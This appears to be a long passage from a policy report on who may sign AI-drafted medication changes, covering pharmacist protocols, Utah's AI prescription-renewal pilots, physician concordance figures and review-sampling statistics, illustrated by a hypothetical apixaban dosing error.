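The guidance doesn't treat an on-screen menu of treatments for doctors as a standing order if nobody can start a treatment until the doctor has written an order for the patient, so the hospital needs no special approval for it. An AI draft that can't take effect until a prescriber signs it looks much like an item on that menu. But if a nurse or pharmacist can put the draft into effect before then, the hospital needs an approved protocol. The protocol would have to state the clinical facts that justify the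 change, because "follow the agent's recommendation" would hardly count as specific criteria.

### Substitution and renewal protocols

Therapeutic substitution replaces one drug with a different drug that has much the same effect. For example, a hospital may stock only one of several similar stomach-acid medicines. Its doctors and pharmacists agree on a list of equivalent doses, so the pharmacist can make the switch without phoning the prescriber each time. Swapping a branded drug for its generic version is simpler because the active ingredient stays the same, and American pharmacists can usually do that without such an agreement.

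Renewal protocols apply the same idea to repeat prescriptions. A clinic decides which drugs qualify, how recently the patient must have seen a clinician and which test results must be on file. A nurse or pharmacist checks each request against these criteria, renews the prescription for a fixed period if it meets them all, and otherwise passes the request to the prescriber. Pharmacy Times' *Recapping 2025 ASHP Midyear* (2026) reports that pharmacists who authorise refills reduce other clinicians' workload and make clinics more efficient. An AI system could do much of the matching. It is harder to notice a reason to refuse that the protocol doesn't cover, such as a patient mentioning that she has started to fall.

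### An emergency refill in Utah

Pharmacists can sometimes act without an agreement. Suppose Mrs Doyle lives in Utah and takes the correct dose of apixaban. One Friday evening she runs out, her prescription has no refills left, and nobody at her doctor's clinic answers the phone.

Mrs Doyle's pharmacist can supply more apixaban without the doctor's authorisation under the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Emergency refills* (2025). Apixaban qualifies because it isn't a controlled drug and she is currently using it. The pharmacist must confirm that no one at the pharmacy has already given her an emergency refill on this prescription, and must judge that a refill is in the interest of her health. The pharmacist must also follow the doctor's original instructions and supply no more than the emergency requires.

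The refill is usually limited to a three-day supply. The pharmacist can supply more if the prescription is on file at the same pharmacy and either has no refills left or expired within the past 30 days. The limit is then a 30-day supply or the quantity last dispensed, whichever is smaller. The pharmacist must tell the doctor about the refill as soon as practicable.

Legislators have loosened these limits over time. Justia's *Emergency refills* (2006) allowed three days at most and directed the pharmacist to contact the practitioner for further instructions. Utah repealed and re-enacted the section in 2020, according to Counsel Stack's *Emergency refills* (2026). Utah Administrative Code's *Operating Standards* (2025) allows a refill of up to 60 days on an exhausted insulin prescription.

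Under the law, the pharmacist may continue Mrs Doyle's treatment but not change it. A pharmacist who thought 2.5 mg was the right dose would have no power under the statute to supply it. The AI agent's mistake would also go uncorrected, because a pharmacist following a wrong prescription would supply the wrong dose again.

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cited this power in defence of Doctronic's AI renewals, pointing out that most states already let pharmacists continue treatment from dispensing records alone. But it conceded that the comparison was "not a complete defense", because a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember previous visits. The emergency law is also much narrower than Doctronic's programme, since it applies once per prescription at a given pharmacy, when the prescriber can't be reached promptly.

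David Nau, a professor of pharmacy at Ohio Northern University, says in Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) that pharmacists should have at least as much authority to renew prescriptions as an AI system that knows less about the patient. Unlike Doctronic's system, a pharmacist can take the blood pressure of someone who asks for more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. This is a good argument for letting pharmacists renew more prescriptions, but only if they actually take the blood pressure.

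### Which changes fit which signer

The table shows the general pattern in the United States and includes unchanged renewals for comparison. State law and hospital policy can narrow or widen what each row allows.

| Change | Who may sign with no agreement | Who may sign under an agreement or protocol | What the signer needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged renewal | Prescriber; pharmacist for a short emergency supply in most states | Pharmacist or nurse using a renewal protocol | Whether the patient still takes and needs the drug, side effects, recent test results where the drug requires them |
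| Same-class substitution | Prescriber | Pharmacist using an approved list | Equivalent doses, allergies, why the prescriber chose the first drug |
| Dose adjustment for kidney function | Prescriber | Pharmacist using a dosing protocol | Recent creatinine, age, current weight, what the drug is for |
| Stopping a drug | Prescriber | Pharmacist, if the agreement covers stopping that drug | Why the patient started it, whether the reason remains, the danger of stopping suddenly |
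| Starting a new drug | Prescriber; pharmacist for certain conditions in some states | Pharmacist under an agreement; nurse under a standing order, for instance for a vaccine | Diagnosis, other medicines, allergies, what the patient wants |
| Controlled drug | Prescriber registered with the DEA | Pharmacist where state law allows it, with the pharmacist's own DEA registration | All of the above that apply, plus recent supplies of controlled drugs from other prescribers |

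A pharmacist who notices a dangerous drug can decline to supply it, and a nurse can hold a dose while asking about it, but neither action ends the order. Accepting an AI agent's suggestion to stop a drug would end the order, so the suggestion needs a different signature from a pharmacist's decision not to dispense the drug that night.

The rules in the row for new drugs are changing fastest. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours less regulation, reports that Idaho began letting pharmacists prescribe in 2018 and that Montana and Colorado followed. Pharmacies in several countries now test for and treat common problems such as strep throat and urinary infections. These pharmacists meet the patient and can ask questions before choosing a drug, so the change gives little support for letting pharmacists approve new drugs from a queue.

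To prescribe controlled drugs, a pharmacist may need both a written agreement and personal authority. *Model Protocol Using Pharmacists on the Care Team to Expand Access* proposes rules that would authorise trained pharmacists to start or adjust medicines for opioid addiction. However, a state protocol cannot replace federal registration, and the identity checks on electronic signatures still apply to the pharmacist. By contrast, a British pharmacist prescriber who is competent to treat the condition can sign for most controlled drugs without a doctor's agreement.

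### How pharmacists and nurses perform as prescribers

Researchers have compared prescribing by nurses and pharmacists with prescribing by doctors many times. Weeks and colleagues (2016), in the Cochrane review *Non-medical prescribing versus medical prescribing*, found 46 studies with 37,337 participants. Nurses prescribed in 26 of them and pharmacists in 20. The review pooled results for common long-term conditions after a year:

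| Measure | Difference with nurse or pharmacist prescribing | Studies and participants |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | 5.31 mmHg lower | 12 studies, 4,229 people |
| HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar | 0.62 percentage points lower | 6 studies, 775 people |
| LDL cholesterol | 0.21 mmol/L lower | 7 studies, 1,469 people |

These good results make it hard to claim that only doctors can adjust long-term medicines well. But the nurses and pharmacists often gave patients extra visits or education, and many could turn to a doctor for help, so we can't tell from the review how much of the benefit came from who signed the prescription. The review found little difference in harm to patients, but its authors had low confidence in that finding because many studies reported harms poorly. For apixaban, harm matters more than any of the three measures in the table.

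*A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops* (Victor et al., 2018) tested pharmacist-managed treatment in 319 Black men with high blood pressure at 52 barbershops in the Los Angeles area. In some shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a pharmacist, who prescribed on the premises under a collaborative practice agreement with the men's doctors. In the others, barbers encouraged customers to change their habits and see a doctor. After six months, systolic blood pressure had fallen by 27.0 mmHg in the pharmacist group and 9.3 mmHg in the comparison group.

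The difference is very large, and it arose under the kind of agreement this view recommends. Much of it probably came from easier access to care. The pharmacists went to places the men already visited, measured their blood pressure repeatedly, and changed the drugs until it came down. Men in the other group had to arrange and attend a doctor's appointment before anyone could change their drugs.

A later Cochrane review, *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant and colleagues, 2018), covered 18 randomised trials and concluded that nurse-led care probably produces similar or better health outcomes for many conditions. It looked at whole consultations, so it is weaker evidence about prescribing in particular. More recent evidence from Australia is much weaker. *Collaborative pharmacist prescribing boosts safety* (O'Donoghue, 2026) reports a survey in which hospital patients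 felt better informed and more included when pharmacists helped with prescribing. Patients can report whether someone explained a drug to them, but their impressions can't establish that the prescribing was safer.

In the barbershop trial, as in ordinary collaborative practice, the pharmacist met the patient before deciding what to change. The results support giving a pharmacist the same job on a ward or in a clinic. They don't show how well the same pharmacist would review a hundred finished AI drafts without meeting the patients, which researchers have to test directly.

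### Mrs Doyle's dose again

Suppose the hospital has a protocol that lets pharmacists adjust apixaban. It requires a creatinine result from the past two days and a weight measured during this admission. The AI agent's draft goes to a pharmacist, who has to enter both figures and their dates before signing.

The 58 kg entry is too old, so the pharmacist looks for a newer one and finds 66 kg recorded that morning, which rules out the lower dose. The pharmacist rejects the draft and leaves the patient on 5 mg. This takes a minute or two, and the pharmacist doesn't need to have met her.

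A pharmacist would also know that the usual arithmetic for kidney dosing can mislead here. Hospitals often estimate kidney function with the Cockcroft-Gault formula, which for a woman is:

(140 − age) × weight × 0.85 ÷ (72 × creatinine)

Mrs Doyle's estimated creatinine clearance also depends on her weight, so the outdated entry distorts it too, giving about 31 millilitres a minute instead of about 35. The American label for apixaban doesn't use this result to set the dose for atrial fibrillation, but the European label recommends half the usual dose when it is between 15 and 29. A general protocol to "reduce doses when kidney function is poor" could therefore lead to a different dose from a protocol that spelled out the rule for apixaban, so the limits have to be written separately for each drug.

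A pharmacist who sees only the draft, which uses the patient's old weight, will probably sign it. This may be worse than having no protocol, because later readers of the record will see that a medicines expert approved the dose and may be less inclined to question it.

The pharmacist at Mrs Doyle's local shop has another chance to question the dose when the new prescription arrives. The shop's records show that she used to take 5 mg, so the cut is easy to notice. But the Utah officials note in their memorandum that dispensing records don't reliably include creatinine and other recent laboratory results. If the pharmacist suspects the dose is wrong, they have to ring the hospital to check, and the ward may have trouble finding anyone who remembers Mrs Doyle.

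Even with the right weight, the hospital pharmacist may not know whether some of it is fluid. A good protocol would send patients whose weight is changing quickly back to their doctor.

### When an AI agent proposes the changes

Existing protocols assume that a person had some reason to look at the patient's dose, such as a new blood test result or something odd that a pharmacist noticed in the chart. An AI agent can review the dose of every patient on apixaban every night. That should uncover changes that busy staff have missed, but it also gives the agent far more opportunities to be wrong.

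Suppose that 1,000 patients take apixaban and 50 of them need a different dose. The agent finds all 50, but also proposes a mistaken change for 2% of the other 950. The pharmacist receives 69 drafts, and 19 of them, more than a quarter, are wrong, even though the agent was right about 98% of the patients who needed no change. These numbers are invented, but the problem affects any system that searches a large group for something uncommon.

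An agent may also propose unusual combinations of changes. A protocol might allow a pharmacist to reduce the doses of a blood pressure drug and a water tablet and to stop a sleeping pill, because each change is reasonable by itself. A human pharmacist would seldom do all three in one afternoon for a frail woman of 81, but an agent might propose them together, and each would fall within its own limit. The protocol probably has no rule about combinations, because human pharmacists didn't need one.

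Supporters of written limits can reply that hospitals should write new limits for AI proposals. A hospital could cap the number of changes per patient, require fresh test results, and send any unusual combination to the treating doctor. The Medicare rule already requires regular review of protocols, and CMS accepts yearly review as the minimum. An agent's behaviour can change with a software update, so a hospital would be wise to also review the limits whenever its supplier changes the system.

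Utah has started to rewrite limits in this way. Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring, but doctors and pharmacists objected to some that remained. In the May 2026 memorandum, officials proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms. For apixaban, they proposed asking about bleeding and new interacting drugs before each refill and sending any worrying answer to a physician. They also proposed a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at around day 90 to check kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug, and a physician's review every six months after that. Current laboratory results would have to be on file before any release.

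The proposals show that people can adapt written limits to AI, but a first attempt may be poor. Officials had relied on the original drug list as a safeguard, yet later asked for laboratory results for a drug on it. The new limits concern renewals, where the dose stays the same, so limits for an agent that changes doses would need to cover much more.

### When the same pharmacist approves and verifies

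Normally a prescriber orders a drug and a pharmacist verifies the order before anyone supplies it. If a pharmacist signs the AI agent's change and then verifies it too, one person has done both jobs. A pharmacist who misses an out-of-date patient weight when signing will probably miss it again when verifying the order a few minutes later.

Suppose that a doctor and a pharmacist each miss one wrong dose in five. If they miss them for unrelated reasons, only one wrong dose in 25 gets past both. If the same pharmacist checks twice instead, the figure stays much closer to one in five. Losing the second person's check therefore matters even if the pharmacist is better at checking doses than the doctor.

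If an agent decides on a medication change and only a pharmacist reviews it, a hospital that used to have two professionals look at each change would now have one. The agent's decision does not replace the first professional's check, because the human checks exist to catch the agent's errors.

A better reply is to use two pharmacists. Pharmacy organisations that want more prescribing power have recognised the problem themselves. In its guidance for pharmacist prescribers, the General Pharmaceutical Council says that different professionals should normally handle prescribing and supply. Becker's Hospital Review reports that in 2024 ASHP's delegates supported independent double checks where a single practitioner orders, dispenses and monitors a drug.

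Two signatures don't guarantee two independent checks. If both pharmacists see 58 kg on the same screen, the second is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. Software may also be doing part of the second check. The National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *AI in Pharmacy* lists prescription verification among the tasks for which pharmacies already use AI. If the verifying software takes the patient's weight from the same chart entry as the agent that drafted the change, it won't detect an error in that entry. The second pharmacist should get the weight and test results from where staff first recorded them, preferably before seeing the proposed dose.

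Small hospitals may have only one pharmacist at night, and some have none on site. A lone pharmacist can ask the doctor on duty to sign the order for an urgent change, and the pharmacist can then verify it as usual. Other changes can wait until a second pharmacist arrives in the morning.

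## The view that an assigned reviewer may sign first and sample later

A pharmacist who works within written limits still signs each change before the patient gets the drug. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the companies it supervises would eventually drop that step. At first, a clinician assigned by the company, who need not know the patient, signs each of the AI system's decisions. If the clinician agrees with the system often enough, the system begins to act alone. The clinician then checks its decisions afterwards, and later checks only a sample.

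On this view, early sign-off protects patients while it produces evidence about the system. Supporters think that once there is enough evidence, the reviewer's time is better spent on patients who need a doctor.

### The case for starting with renewals

Supporters first cite the shortage of doctors. In its proposal to the state, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic says that all but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. The shortage may get worse. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*.

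Renewals are an obvious place to save time. They make up roughly 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). A new patient in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while Doctronic renews a prescription in minutes and, as Medical Economics (2026) reports, charges $4.

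Supporters also argue that ordinary renewals get little individual attention. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes covering clinicians who process queues of requests with limited review of recent tests, and telehealth companies that renew drugs for people whose records they usually can't see. Officials think it unreasonable to hold an AI system to a standard that these services don't meet. They admit that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited, and that missing information matters most in long-term treatment, which Doctronic handles. The comparison is fair up to a point, but it is also a reason to review ordinary renewals more carefully.

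The number of patients who would benefit is harder to estimate. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. That 30% includes people who can't afford their medicine, and a faster renewal does little for them. It does nothing for people who forget their tablets or dislike the side effects. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

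The last argument for this view is that oversight should depend on results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that pilots leave close supervision "on evidence, not on schedule", and that the office demands more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. If a system is as reliable as the doctors who check it, making them approve every renewal for ever would waste time that other patients need.

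### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The signed agreement lists 192 medicines, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The state has since removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and a headache remedy containing butalbital. The programme excludes controlled drugs, injections, short courses of antibiotics and, at least in principle, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes cough and cold remedies, which are odd choices for a programme aimed at chronic conditions. The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose.

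A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photograph of the bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and blood tests.
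4. It approves the renewal or hands the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

Escalation means handing a case to a human because it meets a stated condition. Doctronic's system must escalate if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, a possible complication from the drug, or a case too complex for its rules. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

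Suppose Mrs Doyle goes home with the mistaken 2.5 mg apixaban prescription and later asks Doctronic to renew it. Her bottle and the dispensing record both show 2.5 mg, and she has had no bleeding, so the system may well renew the wrong dose. If she photographs her old 5 mg bottle instead, the system will find the newer prescription and escalate. The rules work when two records disagree, but her most recent records agree because the hospital signed the wrong dose and the pharmacy supplied it.

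### From 250 reviews to a sample

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients, under the signed agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and a yearly review of the whole system |

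Published accounts differ on how the first 250 are counted. Healthesystems describes them as patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Medical Economics describe them as decisions in each drug class. Under the text signed in October 2025, they were patients across the whole programme. The state has since changed the rule, and a group of medicines can now move to phase two once pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has approved the move.

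The new rule is much stricter. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes, and if the state's groups match those classes, physicians will review 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list leaves phase one. But a single group can contain very different drugs. Aspirin is in the same class as apixaban, so easy aspirin renewals could move apixaban into phase two after physicians have reviewed only a few requests for it.

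From phase two onwards, it is less clear who has signed. The agreement allows Doctronic to use its AI to "authorize the renewal", but according to the state's FAQ, a physician signs every refill "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians have set for the system. Signing through the protocol puts a physician's name on a renewal that possibly no clinician has read. The state allows for this in the agreement by promising not to discipline Doctronic's clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals for patients they have never dealt with.

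A protocol of this kind resembles a hospital's standing order, but the Medicare rule for hospitals requires a practitioner to authenticate nearly every order afterwards in the patient's record. In phase three of Utah's plan, physicians never have to look at at least 90% of the renewals.

It also matters who decides when to reduce review. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversaw the programme. After the medical licensing board objected that renewals need clinical judgment, the state set up a working group with it. Officials also plan to have outside evaluators examine new proposals.

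### Results from the first nine months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results for the first five months. Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and physicians thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate. Here are the same percentages for an imaginary 1,000 cases:

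| AI decision | Physician's opinion | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewer agrees with the system, was therefore about 85% overall. The 87 cautious escalations took time but were otherwise fairly harmless, and the state said it welcomed caution in a new system. The 65 doubtful renewals are more worrying. In phase one, a physician could ask for a blood test before the patient got the drug, but in later phases the drug would already be on its way.

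Doctronic cites a higher figure of 97%. Fierce Healthcare reports that this is the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one of two physicians. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so the second review could only raise the figure. Even so, about 22 of our 1,000 imaginary patients would have had a renewal recommended that neither physician accepted on the information available.

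The state's best reply is that doctors also disagree with each other. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risk. If that is right, 91% may be close to the highest score any system could get. But the numbers were small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent check.

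Later figures suggest the programme is less busy than its publicity implies. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and KUER, a Utah radio station, published on 22 October 2026. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals under review, both physicians disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns. Ten volunteer clinicians were checking the results for the state. Doctronic says there have been no adverse events.

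The 72% seems to cover only requests that the AI assessed, while the "fewer than 600" is out of all requests, including any where the patient may have failed the identity check, asked for a drug that isn't on the list or given up. The second figure is more relevant to the argument about access, because about three-quarters of requests did not end in a renewal completed by the AI, and many of those patients presumably still had to find a clinician.

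Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. The September figures suggest that most of its medicines were still in phase one then too, because fewer than 600 completed renewals could have taken at most two groups of medicines past 250 renewals each. The agreement's original 12-month term ended in October 2026, and the office had to decide whether to extend it.

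### What concordance leaves out

The reviewing physicians used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the dispensing record didn't include it, the AI and the physician would probably agree and both be wrong. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who make a similar point about escalation in *JAMA Internal Medicine*: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

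High concordance is also easy to achieve when most requests are routine. In the imaginary 1,000 cases, physicians would have renewed about 742, assuming that "overly cautious" means they would have approved the request. A program that approved everything would therefore have matched them 74% of the time. Doctronic's 85% is clearly better, but most of that agreement came from cases that required no skill.

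The figure also doesn't distinguish serious disagreements from trivial ones. A doubtful renewal of a hay fever spray counts the same as a doubtful renewal of apixaban. Doctronic has dealt with this by grading disagreements for risk, and by the three-month report it had graded all of them as minor-to-moderate or lower. According to the same report, outside testers who tried to mislead the system found possible vulnerabilities, although officials thought typical users were unlikely to come to harm.

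Finally, physicians can agree with a renewal that later harms the patient. A patient taking too little apixaban may have a stroke months after the review, and she and her family may not connect it with an online renewal. The state learns of such cases only if the company or a member of the public reports them. To find out whether the renewals are safe, the state would have to follow patients and compare them with similar people who renewed through a clinic.

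### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that physicians review 100 renewals and find no serious error. The true error rate could still be well above zero, because 100 cases may simply have been lucky. If the chance of a serious error in each case is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing none in n cases is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set the probability of such a record to 5% and solve for p. The answer is close to 3 divided by n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

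| Cases reviewed with no serious error | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even if physicians found no serious errors in phase one, the true rate could therefore still be about one in 83 renewals, or 120 in 10,000. It may be far lower, but 250 cases can't establish that. If the system made one serious error in every 1,000 renewals, physicians would have a 78% chance of finding none in their first 250.

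The table also generously assumes that reviewers notice every serious error, that later patients resemble the early ones, and that the software stays the same. But the company may adjust the software. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after physicians judged many escalations too cautious. That is a sensible use of the results, but the retuned system would differ somewhat from the one physicians reviewed.

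Sampling after sign-off is a reasonable way to discover that the system has a fault, but it does little to protect the patients concerned. Suppose the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and two are seriously wrong. A 10% sample will miss both in about 81 months out of 100. Over a year, it has a 92% chance of including at least one of the 24 errors. But about nine in ten of the errors fall outside the sample, and the rest are found only after the drug has gone out.

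Hospitals could improve on this by sampling apixaban more heavily than hay fever sprays. Doctronic also plans to have a second AI program review every conversation, which would cover the renewals that physicians don't see. It might catch a missed drug interaction, but it couldn't detect an illness that the patient never mentioned.

### Whether the system must see the patient's record

Critics of Doctronic complained that a dispensing record shows which drugs the patient collected but gives little idea of how she is. A full health record may include kidney tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and a note from last month explaining why a doctor stopped the drug. In its May 2026 memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

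- **Option A:** Doctronic may renew a drug only if it can retrieve the patient's record from another provider or the patient accepts a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend one of those two steps on the patient's first or second visit. A patient who declines can still get the renewal, and the company records the reason.
- **Option C:** Nothing changes.

The office chose Option B. It argued that Option A would improve safety only modestly, because the drug list already left out the medicines for which a record matters most. It also argued that Option A would exclude people with no regular doctor, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also wanted to learn why patients refuse to share their records.

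The argument about access is weaker than the 22.1% figure makes it look. Under Option A, a patient with no doctor and no retrievable record could still get a renewal by accepting the free appointment. Option A would exclude only those who refused the appointment, and the memorandum doesn't estimate how many would. A video appointment is a small burden compared with the weeks of waiting that Doctronic is supposed to replace.

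The memorandum's extra rules also give reason to doubt its drug list. The safeguards it proposes for apixaban would apply equally to rivaroxaban, another anticoagulant, and to clopidogrel, which also makes clots less likely. The screening questions cover unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain and planned operations.

For corticosteroids, which reduce inflammation, the office would ban automatic renewal of short, tapering courses. Patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at day 60 and every three months after that to check their blood sugar, bones and adrenal function. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic that can upset the body's salts, Doctronic would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill, and the patient would see a physician at day 90.

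These precautions are sensible, though the rule for diuretics oddly names only chlorthalidone when furosemide and torsemide are also on the list. They also return a lot of work to physicians, so a patient on apixaban might avoid some phone calls but would still need a doctor.

Even the stricter rules might not help Mrs Doyle. They call for a check of her kidney function, and her creatinine of 1.3 is correct. The mistake was in her weight, which the rules for apixaban do not cover. Her full hospital record would contain both the correct weight, 66 kg, and the old one, 58 kg, and the hospital's own agent had already picked the old one.

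### The agreements that followed

Utah has since approved other pilots with more explicit conditions. In one, Legion Health's system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before renewal and agree with the system on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. Physicians then review the next 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99%. The system must pass the patient to a human at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or a severe side effect.

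On 5 October 2026 the state announced three more agreements, which Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) summarises. Nolla Health's agreement goes furthest, because its system can start a treatment as well as renew one. The system scores the severity of a patient's acne from facial photographs taken at five angles, then chooses a cream or other skin treatment from a short list.

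At first, two physicians must review each Nolla prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. Later, the system sends prescriptions itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. In the final phase, they review a sample of at least 10%. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% concordance and no missed "hard stops", the rules that stop the system from treating someone who shouldn't have the drug. The system must turn away or escalate pregnant patients, under-18s and people with severe acne, among others.

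The separate rule for hard stops improves on a single agreement rate, because an average can hide one missed pregnancy. The state also requires care pathway pilots such as Nolla's to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. That report suspends the system's independent work and puts physicians back in charge of every case. Each prescription shows that an AI system started it and includes the overseeing prescriber's National Provider Identifier, which identifies an American clinician, so a pharmacist with a question knows whom to ask. However, that person may not have seen the patient's photographs.

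Like Doctronic, August AI renews long-term medicines for stable adults. In the first phase, licensed prescribers review its renewals before patients get them. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told reporters that the new agreement applies lessons from the earlier pilot. According to KPCW, these include outside evaluators, better links to health records, and a formula for judging which prescriptions are too risky.

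Expect Fitness's system uses a questionnaire to assign diagnosis codes to women with problems such as incontinence or pelvic pain, then drafts home exercises for them. It doesn't prescribe drugs. The first reviewers are licensed physical therapists, who are well placed to judge the exercises, probably better than most physicians. They may find it harder to vouch for a diagnosis based on a questionnaire, since pelvic pain has causes that exercise won't treat.

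The conditions for advancing are stricter, roughly, where mistakes are more dangerous. Nolla can advance with one disagreement in 20, but Legion can't advance with one in 50. Mistakenly prescribing an acne cream usually causes a few weeks of sore skin, whereas mistakenly renewing an antidepressant may be far more serious. Doctronic's 91% agreement in its first physician reviews would have failed both tests.

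No Utah pilot covers a change like Mrs Doyle's. The refill agreements forbid the AI from changing a dose, and the exception for first prescriptions covers only acne treatments. The pilots therefore offer no direct evidence that a hospital may let an agent adjust anticoagulants and check a sample of the changes afterwards.

### Acting unless a physician objects

In another design, physicians can veto an AI model's decision but don't have to sign it off. In the daGOAT transplant trial (2025), an AI model estimated the risk of severe graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted immune cells attack the patient's body. If the risk was high, the model's decision to give a preventive drug took effect unless a physician vetoed it.

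Unlike retrospective review, a veto lets the physician stop the drug before the patient takes it. It also avoids delay when nobody has time to sign. Staff are close by and check a transplant patient's condition frequently, so someone has a fair chance of noticing a bad decision.

But under a veto, an order takes effect even if the physician is too busy to review it. Mrs Doyle stays on the correct dose if a dose cut needs a signature and the doctor never gets to it, but she receives 2.5 mg if the cut takes effect unless the doctor objects by midnight. The record also no longer shows whether the doctor considered and accepted the order or never saw it. A hospital that uses a veto should confine it to decisions where waiting is more dangerous than acting, and should at least require the physician to open the case.

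### Reviewing a consultation later

Google's g-AMIE study (2025) separated the consultation from the physician's review but still required that review before the AI could act. The system questioned a patient by text but could not give individual medical advice. It then drafted a summary, a likely diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A primary care physician later read and edited these drafts and decided whether to send the message.

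The researchers compared g-AMIE with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians who worked under the same restriction, using 60 scenarios with actors as patients. The system took better histories and wrote better summaries, and reviewers rated the final supervised decisions more highly. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the clinicians, because they don't normally question patients without giving advice. The actors also followed a script, whereas real patients may leave out the most important fact.

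For medication changes, this arrangement protects patients more than Utah's later phases do. The physician can review cases at a convenient time, perhaps from a different city, but the patient doesn't receive the drug until the physician has decided. This would save less labour than reviewing a 10% sample, but it would remove much of the wait for an appointment, which is the problem Utah's officials set out to solve.

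### Licensing the AI system

Some people think an AI system should earn a licence before it prescribes without a clinician's approval. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to "something that is not human". He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors. TechTarget reports that he called in *Health Affairs* for common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practise.

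The State of Utah wants the medical board to assess four long-term models, including licensing. Under licensing, the FDA would evaluate the AI system's training, the state would monitor a "digital residency", and the licensing division would enforce the rules afterwards. The other three models would require AI to work under a physician's supervision, be validated in clinical trials, or be monitored continuously while in use.

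The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would remove the possible federal obstacle that Gerke and her colleagues identified. It would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorised it. A company that has an agreement with Utah would therefore still need the FDA's decision. The bill would leave states and hospitals to decide how many of the system's prescriptions a clinician should check.

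Licensing would have some advantages over separate agreements. Every company would face the same test, and a regulator could withdraw permission across the state at once. But a doctor's licence rests partly on the assumption that someone who passed the examinations will still know the material next year, whereas a software update can change how an AI system handles thousands of patients overnight. An AI system's licence would therefore have to cover a particular version and task, and the company would need to test the system again after any substantial change.

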